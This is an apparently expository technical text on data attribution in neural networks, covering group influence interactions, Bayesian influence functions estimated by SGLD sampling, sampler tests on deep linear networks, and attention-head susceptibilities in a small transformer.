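The linear datamodeling score assumes that the influences of individual examples add up to the influence of a group. This assumption works reasonably well for random subsets, but it can fail badly for groups of similar examples. Suppose the test loss is $\tfrac12w^2$, the trained weight is $w=0$, and removing any one of ten near-duplicates increases $w$ by 0.1. The slope of the test loss is zero at $w=0$, so the individual influences are all zero, as is their sum. But removing one example raises the loss by 0.005, and removing all ten moves $w$ to 1 and raises the loss by 0.5, a hundred times as much.

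Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term to account for this. For a group $S$ of examples, let $u_S = \sum_{i\in S}\bar H^{-1}r_i$, where $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the mean loss over $N$ examples and $r_i$ is an example's gradient. Removing the group then changes $f$ by approximately

$$\frac1N\,g^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S,$$

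where $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$. The first term is the usual sum of influences, and the second contains an interaction for every pair of examples. In logistic regression, the interaction is positive for two similar inputs with the same label and negative for two similar inputs with different labels. When someone adds examples to reduce a loss, a positive interaction reduces the combined benefit.

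The formula was tested on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model that ranged from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. The rank correlation between the sum of influences and the retraining results was strong in some combinations and almost zero in others. Adding the interaction term improved the correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. An earlier correction, which refines the predicted change in the weights instead of the response of $f$, gave unstable results.

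The interaction term also helped to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Heo and colleagues selected 5 per cent of about 270,000 examples and measured average performance on seven tasks. Random selection gave 63.0, choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave 57.3, and including interactions gave 66.9. Individual scores can be poor guides to selection because the top examples tend to duplicate one another.

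The interaction term uses the covariance twice, so it is more sensitive to the Gaussian approximation. In the three-weight loss, let an example push only weight 1 and let $f$ be half the square of weight 2. The example's interaction with a duplicate of itself is $4.74^2 = 22.4$ under the full matrix and zero under a diagonal one. A damping of 0.1 reduces the full-matrix value to 5.1, a factor of 4.4, but reduces the covariance by a factor of only 2.1. Heo and colleagues used damping and EK-FAC, so their results don't show how well the term would work if the covariance included couplings between layers.

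Interactions can also prevent an exact division of influence among layers. Even with a block-diagonal covariance, an example that moves only layer 1 can interact with one that moves only layer 2 if $H_f$ couples the two layers. If $f$ is half the square of the sum of two weights, one in each layer, and each example moves a different weight by one unit, the pair has an interaction of 1 that can't be assigned to either layer alone.

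## Replacing the Gaussian formula with posterior samples

Every influence estimate so far has needed the inverse of a curvature matrix, and each way of approximating that inverse introduces its own errors. Researchers can avoid the inverse by drawing samples from the posterior and measuring how the losses of different examples vary together across those samples. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, which Philipp Kreer and colleagues revised in March 2026, applies this method to networks with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The method drops several assumptions of the Gaussian formula, but the practical version reintroduces a Gaussian.

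### From a derivative to a covariance

A classical influence function predicts how a quantity $f$ changes at the trained weights. The Bayesian influence function predicts how its posterior average $\langle f\rangle$ changes. If training example $m$ counts slightly more than before, that average becomes

$$\langle f\rangle_\epsilon = \frac{\int f(w)\,e^{-L(w)-\epsilon\,\ell_m(w)}\,dw}{\int e^{-L(w)-\epsilon\,\ell_m(w)}\,dw}.$$

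Differentiating the numerator at $\epsilon = 0$ contributes $-\langle f\,\ell_m\rangle$, and differentiating the denominator contributes $+\langle f\rangle\langle\ell_m\rangle$. Together they give

$$\frac{d\langle f\rangle_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell_m).$$

Suppose $f$ is the loss on a test question. If weight settings that do well on the training example also tend to do well on the question, the covariance is positive, and giving the example more weight lowers the average loss on the question. Elliott and Murfet stress that the identity is exact for any posterior, singular or not, and doesn't assume a large dataset.

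The covariance includes the cross terms between layers that a block-diagonal matrix leaves out, such as the influence of 4.74 between weights 1 and 2 in the three-weight loss.

### The terms that the Gaussian formula drops

To recover the classical formula, replace the posterior by its Laplace approximation and expand both functions around the trained weights. Let $g$ and $r$ be the gradients of $f$ and $\ell_m$, and let $H_f$ and $H_m$ be their Hessians. Kreer and colleagues obtain

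$$-\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell_m) \approx -\,g^\top H^{-1}r \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(H_f H^{-1}H_m H^{-1}\right) - \cdots$$

The first term is the classical influence. The second comes from the curvature of the two functions, and the remaining terms involve their third and higher derivatives. Products of a linear and a quadratic term vanish because a Gaussian is symmetric about its centre. Since $H$ grows in proportion to the number of examples $n$, the first term shrinks as $1/n$ and the second as $1/n^2$, so the classical influence dominates for a fixed network with enough data. But the trace in the second term adds up contributions from every direction in weight space, so it may not be small when a network has far more weights than examples.

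Sometimes the second term accounts for the whole effect. Upweighting every training example in the three-weight loss by 10 per cent leaves the trained weights unchanged but lowers the marginal variance of weight 1 by 0.48. The classical influence on $w_1^2$ is zero, but the second term predicts a fall of 0.53.

This expansion still assumes a Gaussian posterior. Elliott and Murfet drop this assumption for regular models and find that the third derivatives of the training loss also contribute at order $1/n^2$. Suppose, for example, that the mean loss over 100 data points is $\tfrac12w^2+\tfrac16w^3+\tfrac1{24}w^4$. The loss rises more steeply for positive $w$ than for negative $w$, so the posterior is skewed toward negative $w$, and the covariance of $w^2$ with $w$ is about −0.0002. A Gaussian centred on zero makes this covariance exactly zero, however many terms of the expansion one keeps.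 The difference is small compared with the variance of $w$, which is about 0.01, but it matters for quantities whose gradient vanishes at the trained weights, because the larger first term of their expansion is zero.

### Sampling near the trained weights

A trained network is one point in a posterior that may contain many separate regions, and nobody can sample them all. Kreer and colleagues therefore sample a localised posterior,

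$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta\,\bar L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean training loss and $w^*$ the trained weights. The localisation strength $\gamma$ keeps the samples near $w^*$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ changes how much the data count, so that $n\beta$ acts as an effective number of examples. If $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the mean loss, the Laplace approximation to this distribution has precision $n\beta\bar H+\gamma I$. Its leading term is therefore the damped influence function, and the equivalent damping on the mean-loss scale is $\gamma/(n\beta)$.

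The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which turns ordinary training steps into a sampler by adding noise:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Record the current loss of every training example under study and the value of every query.
3. Draw a random batch of training data and compute the gradient of its mean loss, $\nabla\bar L_B(w)$.
4. Update the weights by $w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla\bar L_B(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\right]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise.
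5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds or thousands of times, in several independent chains, and discard the earliest draws if necessary.
6. Compute the covariance between each example's recorded losses and each query's recorded values, and flip the sign.

For language models, recording each token's loss separately gives the influence of every token on every other token from the same run. In their qualitative comparisons, Kreer and colleagues divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses, because examples with highly variable losses would otherwise dominate.

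Estimating influence requires only individual covariances, not the inverse of a covariance matrix, so a few hundred draws can be informative. The random error is still considerable. A correlation near zero has a standard error of 0.05 with 400 independent draws, and the error is larger with SGLD because successive draws are far from independent.

### Images, words and retraining

On Inception-v1, an image classifier, the method and EK-FAC selected similar training images as influential. Both ranked the same training image first for three of the four query images shown in the paper's longer comparison. For a photograph of a terrier, both selected images of other terriers.

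Sampling and EK-FAC sometimes disagreed about the sign of an influence. For a query image of a lemon, sampling predicted that more training on oranges would help, while EK-FAC predicted that it would hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different resolutions, since oranges help a network recognise fruit in general but not tell one fruit from another. Damping alone can also reverse the sign. In the three-weight loss, if an example's gradient is $(1,0,0)$ and the query gradient is $(0.5,1,0)$, the influence is +2.1 without damping and negative once the damping exceeds 0.8.

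On the language model Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations between tokens linked words to their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals to their spellings. The results for whole passages were less impressive. For a query in which an assistant describes its objective function, neither method found training sequences obviously related to it, though there were only 400 candidates.

Retraining gives a firmer test. Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with about two million weights on CIFAR-10, then retrained it on 100 random subsets and repeated this with five seeds. Sampling and EK-FAC had similar linear datamodeling scores. EK-FAC scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error, when the subsets came from a large pool of images, and sampling scored higher for small pools. Both beat GradSim and TRAK, a method that compares randomly compressed gradients. The scores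 varied substantially between seeds, but they varied in the same direction for all the methods. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions don't fully capture the effect of changing the data. They also say they cannot tell whether sampling's lead on small pools came from higher-order terms or from errors in EK-FAC.

Another reason for caution is that the formula, as written, ranks the test images within each subset instead of ranking the subsets for each test image. A method could then do well by predicting which images are hard for every network, and we would learn little about the effect of particular training data.

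The only language model they retrained was Pythia-14M, which they fine-tuned on random halves of 4,096 sequences of Wikipedia text.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Sampling | 0.110 | 0.112 |

Sampling scored half as high as EK-FAC and lower than GradSim, which uses no curvature. Its score of 0.110 was the best from a wide search over sampler settings. The spread is large, so the ranking is uncertain, but these results give no sign that sampling the posterior instead of fitting a Gaussian to it improves influence attribution in language models.

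### Cost and model size

EK-FAC must fit and store its matrices before it can score anything, and the time this takes grows with the cube of a layer's width. Sampling needs no such stage but must evaluate every training example and every query at every draw.

EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling on the small ResNet, but Kreer and colleagues found sampling about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models, with the same peak GPU memory. The Pythia comparison favours sampling because it used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, while EK-FAC first had to fit its matrices on a million data points. EK-FAC could have reused those matrices for any number of later queries. At the scale of Grosse and colleagues' search over 10 million sequences, the same 2,000 draws would require 20 billion sequence evaluations. The slides for the paper's ICLR 2026 presentation list 50 million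 tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters among the sampling method's limitations.

Nobody retrained these larger models, so the accuracy of the timed methods on them is unknown. The chains also look short. Where the loss is flat, the plain SGLD update takes about $2/(\eta\gamma)$ steps to lose its dependence on the starting point, which is 1,333 steps with the settings for the timing comparison. Each chain had 500 steps, all of which were included in the estimate. By the end of the chain, the variance in a flat direction would have reached only 53 per cent of its target. A sampler that adapts its step size, which Kreer and colleagues recommend, would behave differently, but their list of settings doesn't specify which runs used one.

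### All the weights, or one component

Kreer and colleagues count flexibility as an advantage of sampling because EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. They overstate this limit when they say it excludes attention, since a head's query, key, value and output matrices are all linear maps, and Chen and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to them. But EK-FAC doesn't cover the scale factors in normalisation layers, and its users have to decide which matrices share a block. SGLD needs only losses and gradients, so it can move all the weights at once and include every coupling between them.

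The result is then a single number for the whole network. Unlike the vectors in the damped formula, the covariance between two losses can't be split by layer. The obvious way to study one component is to sample only its weights and hold the rest at their trained values, which again gives the conditional distribution. In the three-weight loss, sampling weight 1 or weight 2 alone would miss the influence of 4.74 between them. Adding up the results for all components therefore leaves out the same cross terms as a block-diagonal matrix, although it allows for a non-Gaussian shape within each component.

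One could instead sample all the weights and replace $f$ by its linear approximation in one component's weights, $g_C^\top(w_C-w_C^*)$. To first order, this would attribute influence to the component whose weights change, while keeping the other components' effects on those weights. The paper doesn't try this, and the conference slides list as an open question what the method can reveal about a model's internal structure.

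Restricting which weights are sampled already affects the published results. Kreer and colleagues report sampling only the attention weights in their language experiments, except in the cost comparison and one set of additional examples, where they also sampled the MLP weights. Grosse and colleagues held attention fixed and varied the MLPs, so the main language results of the two studies describe different parts of a transformer. The restriction may also have lowered the score on Pythia-14M, because fine-tuning could change all of that model's weights, and a sampler confined to attention would miss any influence that passed through the MLPs. Kreer and colleagues instead attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling language models.

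### The Gaussian that remains

The localising term is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the same precision $\gamma$ for every weight. In directions where the loss is flat, only this term limits the samples, so their variance is $1/\gamma$, the same as in a damped Laplace approximation. The method needs no inverse Hessian, but in these directions the samples still depend on the chosen value of $\gamma$.

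The table shows how strong the localising term was in each experiment. The last column shows the result of using the same settings for the two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$, at the point $(1,1)$. Without a localising term, small changes to the two weights could offset each other completely, so the correlation between the weights would be close to −1.

| Experiment | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Equivalent damping | Standard deviation in flat directions | Correlation of $w_1$ and $w_2$ |
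|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, influential images | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-2.8B, related tokens | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 0.012 | −0.22 |
| Pythia, cost comparison | 30 | 300 | 10 | 0.058 | −0.09 |
| ResNet-9, retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.010 | −0.02 |
| Pythia-14M, retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 0.004 | −0.02 |

With the ResNet settings, two weights that can freely compensate for each other would look independent. Effects that pass between layers weaken in the same way. When an example pushes weight 1 of the three-weight loss, the shift in weight 2 is 0.9 times the shift in weight 1 without damping, 0.2 times with a damping of 3.5, and 0.02 times with a damping of 50. Sampling all the weights includes the couplings between layers in principle, but strong localisation can remove most of their effect. A real network will have some directions with far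 more curvature than these small examples, and in those directions the data would still outweigh the localisation.

Strong localisation also hides non-Gaussian shapes. For a single weight with mean loss $w^4/4$ and $n\beta = 200$, the variance without localisation is 0.048. Setting $\gamma$ to 10,000 reduces it to 0.0001. At $w=0.01$, the localising term then contributes 0.5 to the exponent and the loss contributes only 0.0000005, so the samples would be indistinguishable from the localising Gaussian. But small movements add up across a network. With two million weights, a typical sample in flat directions would lie about 14 units from the trained weights, which may be far enough for higher-order terms to matter.

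Like damped removal scores, the results also depend on how the network scales its weights, because $\gamma$ is the same for every weight. If the example and the query both depend only on the product $w_1w_2$, the settings $(1,1)$ and $(2,0.5)$ are equivalent, but the leading term of the influence differs between them by 3 per cent with a damping of 0.1 and by a factor of two with a damping of 50.

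In the ResNet test, EK-FAC used a damping of only $10^{-8}$, so the two methods had very different variances in flat directions, but they predicted retraining about equally well. This may be because the retrained networks went through the data only once and had little time to move along flat directions. Their similar accuracy does not show which variances are right for attribution within the network.

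### Choosing the settings

Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ help define the posterior under study, and that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose them. On the ResNet, they varied $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000, which changes the equivalent damping from 0.33 to 1,000. With the first 100 draws discarded, the retraining scores were stable wherever the sampler's loss settled, though some combinations of settings diverged. This stability is convenient for ranking training images, but it also means that the score does little to narrow down which localised posterior is appropriate. On Pythia-14M, the score did depend on the settings.

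*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a similar search on a deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices together with no nonlinear step between them. It compares predicted changes in loss over the course of training with the actual changes when networks are retrained leaving out one example at a time. The correlation between the two varied smoothly with $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the step size, and the main results use the combination with the highest correlation. This shows that some setting can match retraining well, but choosing it required the retraining results that the method is supposed to predict.

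### Samplers tested against known answers

Even with agreed settings, SGLD may not sample the intended distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and that deep linear networks exceed it. With $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so for two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly. Large steps can then overshoot by increasing amounts. For the loss $w^4/4$ with $n\beta=1$ and a step size of 0.01, a noiseless step from $w=30$ lands at −105, and the next step is far larger. Localisation makes this less likely, but the proofs still don't apply.

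Hitchcock and Hoogland instead tested samplers on deep linear networks, whose exact learning coefficients are known. One can estimate the coefficient from samples as $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss above the starting point. They compared plain SGLD with four variants on networks of up to about 100 million weights. Two of the variants, RMSProp-SGLD and an Adam-like version, adjust each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. In the larger networks, both gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did. Plain SGLD could also be accurate on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged there.

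The errors depended on how singular the starting point was. In smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most singular ones, where many families of solutions cross. The two adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. They also sampled individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where no exact answer exists. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent estimates over training and failed visibly when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values.

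These tests used much weaker localisation than the influence experiments. With a million examples, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=1/\log n$, the equivalent damping was about 0.00001, compared with 3.5 to 100 in Kreer and colleagues' work. Stronger localisation should make sampling easier because it brings the target closer to a Gaussian, but being closer to a Gaussian also removes much of the reason to sample.

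A correct learning coefficient doesn't guarantee correct covariances either. The three-weight loss has a coefficient of 1.5. Its diagonal Gaussian has uncorrelated weights, each with a variance of 1, and samples from it also raise the loss by exactly 1.5 on average. A sampler could therefore pass this test while missing the correlation of −0.9 between weights 1 and 2. If an example pushes one of these weights and a query depends on the other, the sampler would miss the example's entire influence on the query.

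## How attention heads respond to changes in the data

Researchers can also use posterior samples to measure how a single attention head responds when the mix of training data changes. In small language models, these measurements separate heads with different functions surprisingly well. It is less clear whether they detect anything that a Gaussian approximation would miss. Part of each head's measured response also comes from weights outside the head.

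### A loss for one component

In this section, $L$ is the mean loss per training example, $H$ is its Hessian at the trained weights $w^*$, and $t$ is the effective number of examples, written $n\beta$ earlier. With a flat prior, the Laplace approximation has precision $tH$ and covariance $H^{-1}/t$.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, split the weights into those of a chosen component, $v$, and all the others, $u$. They describe the component with the function

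$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w)-L(w^*)\big].$$

The bracket is the rise in loss above its trained value. The Dirac delta $\delta(u-u^*)$ is an infinitely narrow spike that restricts an average to settings where every weight outside the component has its trained value. The function, which we can call the component loss, therefore measures how much the loss rises when only the component's weights change. Its average over samples of the component's weights, multiplied by $t$, gives a learning coefficient for the component.

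Now replace a small share $h$ of the training data with data from another source, such as legal opinions. The component's susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi_C$ changes, divided by $t$:

$$\chi_C = \frac1t\,\frac{d\langle\phi_C\rangle_h}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\Delta L).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the mean loss on the new data minus the mean loss on the original data. Replacing the mean loss on the new data with the loss $\ell_z$ of a single token $z$ in its context gives the response to that token, or its susceptibility. Token susceptibilities average to zero over the original data, and their average over another dataset gives the response to that dataset. Baker and colleagues checked this by comparing the averages with responses measured separately for mixtures containing 10 per cent new data. The correlation was 0.958, and the slope was 9.8,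 compared with a predicted 10.

A negative susceptibility means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head helps to predict the token. They call a negative susceptibility "expression" and a positive one "suppression".

The term susceptibility comes from physics, and Elliott and Murfet illustrate it with a simulated magnet. The magnet is a 20 by 20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down, with a wall down the middle that has one gap. They measured the covariance between a single spin in the left half and the total spin of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the spin's own half could be 25 or more times as large as the covariance with the other half, so the measurements alone revealed the wall. But every spin in the magnet could fluctuate, so a disturbance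 could reach a distant region through the spins in between. The component loss fixes all the other weights, so it omits the corresponding indirect effects in the network, as a conditional variance does.

### What the first terms depend on

Elliott and Murfet expand the covariance between two functions of the weights in powers of $1/t$. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ are smooth and $H$ is invertible, the leading term is

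$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\psi) \approx \frac1t\,\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\nabla\psi = \frac1t\sum_i\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\partial_i\phi\;\partial_i\psi,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along the $i$-th eigenvector of $H$, and $\partial_i$ is the slope in that direction. Apart from sign and scale, this is the classical influence function. Flat directions dominate because the posterior is widest there. In the three-weight loss, its variance along the flattest direction is 19 times its variance along the steepest.

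The leading term is zero for a loss observable, since the gradient of the loss vanishes at the trained weights. The next term is then the largest. Let $A$ and $\Phi$ be the second and third derivatives of $\phi$, let $b$ and $B$ be the gradient and Hessian of $\psi$, let $T$ be the third derivatives of $L$, and let $\Sigma = H^{-1}$. If $\nabla\phi=0$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\psi)\approx\frac{1}{2t^2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma B\Sigma)+(\Sigma b)^\top(\Phi{:}\Sigma)-b^\top\Sigma A\Sigma\,(T{:}\Sigma)-(\Sigma b)^\top\big(T{:}(\Sigma A\Sigma)\big)\Big].$$

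$T{:}M$ is the vector whose $i$-th entry is $\sum_{jk}T_{ijk}M_{jk}$. The two terms with $T$ exist only because the training loss is not quadratic. If the posterior were the Laplace Gaussian, just the other two terms would remain.

Those two terms explain the covariance of −0.0002 between $w^2$ and $w$ in the previous section's one-weight loss with a cubic term. The Laplace approximation sets this covariance to zero. With $A=2$, $b=T=\Sigma=1$, $B=\Phi=0$ and $t=100$, the formula gives $-2/t^2 = -0.0002$. Half of this comes from the cubic term moving the posterior mean from 0 to about −0.005, and the other half comes from the posterior's skew. A variational Gaussian can shift its mean but cannot be skewed, so it would give only about −0.0001.

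These expansions fail when $H$ has no inverse. Elliott and Murfet then use a result called the splitting lemma, which says that suitable curved coordinates $x$ and $y$ separate the loss into

$$L = \tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i x_i^2 + g(y).$$

The sum is over the directions with nonzero curvature, and $g$ contains only cubic and higher terms. For the two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$ and target 1, we can take $x = w_1w_2-1$ and let $y$ be the position along the curve of minima. The loss is then exactly $\tfrac12x^2$, and $g$ is zero. A Gaussian can describe the posterior in $x$, but no expansion around a single point captures the posterior's spread in $y$.

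### Does structure in the responses prove that the loss is not quadratic?

Elliott and Murfet apply the $1/t^2$ formula to the loss of the whole network. If $K=L-L(w^*)$ and the network has $d$ weights, two of the four terms cancel and leave

$$\mathrm{Cov}(K,\ell_z-L)\approx\frac{1}{2t^2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\nabla^2\ell_z)-d-(\Sigma\nabla\ell_z)^\top(T{:}\Sigma)\Big].$$

They argue that the curvature part, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\nabla^2\ell_z)-d$, averages to zero over the data and carries no information about which data points couple to which directions. Any structure would then have to come from $T$, so they call the structured responses that Baker and colleagues found "direct evidence" that the cubic term is nonzero.

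The argument doesn't establish this, because a term that averages to zero can still differ between data points. Suppose a model has one weight, and half the data have loss $\tfrac34w^2$ and half have loss $\tfrac14w^2$. The mean loss is $\tfrac12w^2$ and $T$ is zero, but the covariance is $+0.25/t^2$ for every point in one half and $-0.25/t^2$ for every point in the other. A plot of the responses would show two separate clusters. The cubic part also averages to zero over the data, because the gradients $\nabla\ell_z$ cancel at a minimum, so averaging to zero doesn't distinguish the two parts.

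The formula also concerns the whole network's loss, whereas Baker and colleagues measured component losses. With several heads, curvature can create more detailed structure, because the loss on one token may curve mainly along one head's weights and the loss on another token mainly along a different head's weights.

These models very probably have cubic terms, because an attention head multiplies query weights by key weights. Even the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ has a cubic part, $ab(a+b)$, when the two weights change from $(1,1)$ by $a$ and $b$. But clusters or principal components in the responses are not the right evidence for these terms.

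A sharper test would compare different next tokens after the same context. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the Gauss-Newton part of a token's curvature depends on the context but not on which token follows. Differences between possible next tokens must therefore come from the cubic part, the curvature that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits, or higher-order terms.

### An estimator with two kinds of samples

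No ordinary posterior sample has every weight outside a head exactly at its trained value, so one cannot evaluate $\phi_C$ on such samples. Baker and colleagues therefore run SGLD in two ways. One set of chains moves only the head's weights, and another moves all the weights. If $\mathbb E_C$ and $\mathbb E_{\text{all}}$ are averages over the two sets, the estimate is

$$\hat\chi_C = -\,\mathbb E_C[K\,\Delta L]+\mathbb E_C[K]\;\mathbb E_{\text{all}}[\Delta L].$$

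This is not an ordinary covariance, because the averages come from different distributions. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb E_C[K]\,\mathbb E_C[\Delta L]$ shows what it contains:

$$\hat\chi_C = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_C(K,\Delta L)+\mathbb E_C[K]\,\big(\mathbb E_{\text{all}}[\Delta L]-\mathbb E_C[\Delta L]\big).$$

The covariance describes how the head's own average loss responds to the data while the rest of the network stays fixed. The remaining part describes how the data change the posterior probability at the other weights' trained values. This probability affects the average of $\phi_C$ because the delta function counts only settings with the other weights at those values. Data that constrain the other weights more tightly raise this probability, which raises the head's measured response even if the head has not changed.

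For a purely quadratic loss, we can work out both parts exactly. Let $B$ be the Hessian of $\Delta L$ and $d_C$ the number of weights in the component. Any constant or linear part of $\Delta L$ drops out. The averages are

$$\mathbb E_C[K]=\frac{d_C}{2t},\qquad \mathbb E_C[\Delta L]=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B_{CC}H_{CC}^{-1})}{2t},\qquad \mathbb E_{\text{all}}[\Delta L]=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(BH^{-1})}{2t},$$

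and the covariance within the component is $\mathrm{tr}(B_{CC}H_{CC}^{-1})/(2t^2)$. Substituting them gives

$$\hat\chi_C=-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B_{CC}H_{CC}^{-1})}{2t^2}+\frac{d_C}{4t^2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(BH^{-1})-\mathrm{tr}(B_{CC}H_{CC}^{-1})\Big].$$

This formula doesn't appear in Elliott and Murfet's paper, but it follows directly from the estimator described there. Correlations between components can enter the formula only through the full inverse $H^{-1}$ in the square brackets. But the bracketed term is usually nonzero even without such correlations, because the full trace also includes the contributions of all the other components.

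The three-weight loss shows how misleading this can be. In this example, each weight is a component, and a change in the data adds curvature 1 to a single weight. The table gives the responses in units of $1/t^2$.

| Weight that gains curvature | Coupling between weights 1 and 2 | Response of weight 1 | Response of weight 2 | Response of weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 2 | 0.9 | 1.32 | 0.57 | 1.32 |
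| Weight 2 | None | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weight 3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

When weight 2 gains curvature, the coupling raises the response of weight 1 from 0.25 to 1.32. It does the same for weight 3, which is coupled to nothing, and changes the sign of weight 2's response. With or without the coupling, the covariance within each component would give responses of 0, −0.50 and 0 for weights 1, 2 and 3. Only weight 2 would respond, which is correct because it is the weight that the new data constrain.

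In a larger component, the shared part can dominate. With 30,000 weights, the factor $d_C/4$ is 7,500, while the factor on the component's own covariance is one half.

The formula also qualifies a common interpretation, described by Baker and colleagues, of the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the component's learning coefficient. For a quadratic loss, that coefficient is $d_C/2$ whatever the data, so its rate of change is zero, but the responses in the table are nonzero. The two differ because the susceptibility still measures the original loss after the data change, whereas the learning coefficient uses the loss on the new data. Baker and colleagues derive the link by letting the measured loss change with the data, but the estimator keeps it fixed.

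All these expressions assume a flat prior, but the experiments used a localisation strength of 300 with $t=30$, which is equivalent to a damping of 10. With that damping, the coupling in the three-weight loss raises weight 1's response to data about weight 2 by less than 1 per cent, instead of multiplying it by five. The damping would weaken couplings less along directions with much higher curvature.

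### What standardisation removes

Raw susceptibilities have different scales for different heads, partly because the estimator leaves out the posterior density of the other weights at their trained values. For a given head, this factor is the same for every token, so dividing the head's responses by their standard deviation across tokens cancels it. Baker and colleagues also subtract each head's mean. The standardised values show which tokens a head responds to relatively strongly, but not which of two heads responds more, so they cannot be used to divide an effect among heads.

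Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, add another step. After standardising each head, they subtract each token's mean across heads, which removes the pattern that all heads share. For a quadratic loss, this has a consequence that is easier to see if we rewrite the estimate as

$$\hat\chi_C=\frac{1}{4t^2}\Big[d_C\,\mathrm{tr}(BH^{-1})-(d_C+2)\,\mathrm{tr}(B_{CC}H_{CC}^{-1})\Big].$$

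The full inverse appears only in $\mathrm{tr}(BH^{-1})$, which has the same value for every head. If all heads have the same size, subtracting the mean across heads removes this term. The first two rows of the table are then identical, at 0.25, −0.50 and 0.25, and the coupling no longer affects the result. Standardising each head first means the subtraction removes the term less exactly, because its weight then differs slightly between heads.

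The remainder depends mainly on how sharply each token's loss curves along a head's own weights compared with the mean loss. A block-diagonal Gaussian with one block per head contains the same information. This holds only for a quadratic loss, but it means sampling all the weights does not by itself make the final comparison between heads sensitive to their correlations.

### Sixteen heads in a small transformer

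Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and no multilayer perceptrons. Earlier research had identified what several of the heads do, so the method's results can be checked against those findings. For each layer, Baker and colleagues built a table with one column per head and rows for 20,000 tokens from each of many datasets. They standardised the columns and applied principal component analysis, which finds the patterns across heads that account for the most variance.

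| Layer | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 95.34% | 1.83% | 0.73% |
| Second layer | 99.14% | 0.39% | 0.11% |

The leading component has about the same weight on every head, which implies an average correlation between heads of about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second. Baker and colleagues interpret this component as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words, because it is broadly positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences, and negative for word beginnings and spaces.

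Such close agreement between heads with different functions could also come from the estimator. Its shared part is $\mathbb E_{\text{all}}[\Delta L]$, which is the same for all heads, multiplied by a head-specific number that standardisation removes. Random changes to all the weights probably raise the loss most for predictions that were nearly certain. A token with a predicted probability of 99 per cent has a loss of 0.01, and one with a probability of 5 per cent has a loss of 3.0. Guessing at random among the model's 5,000 tokens gives a loss of 8.5, which is an increase of about 8.5 for the first token and 5.5 for the second. Word endings, closing brackets and repetitions are often easy to predict from context, so this difference would produce the observed signs in every head, including heads that have nothing to do with those tokens.

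If this explanation is right, a positive value does not necessarily mean that a head suppresses the token. The signs would also be evidence that the loss is not quadratic, since very confident predictions have little Gauss-Newton curvature at the trained weights. Computing $\mathrm{Cov}_C(K,\Delta L)$ separately would show how much of the leading component comes from the heads themselves.

The second component accounts for a small share of the variance but is more informative, because it separates the model's induction circuit from its other heads. The circuit consists of two induction heads in the second layer and three heads in the first layer that pass them information about the previous or current token. All five have positive weights on this component, and all the other heads have negative weights. In the data, repeated sequences lie at one end of the component and word endings at the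 other. The circuit appeared in the same way in models trained from four random seeds.

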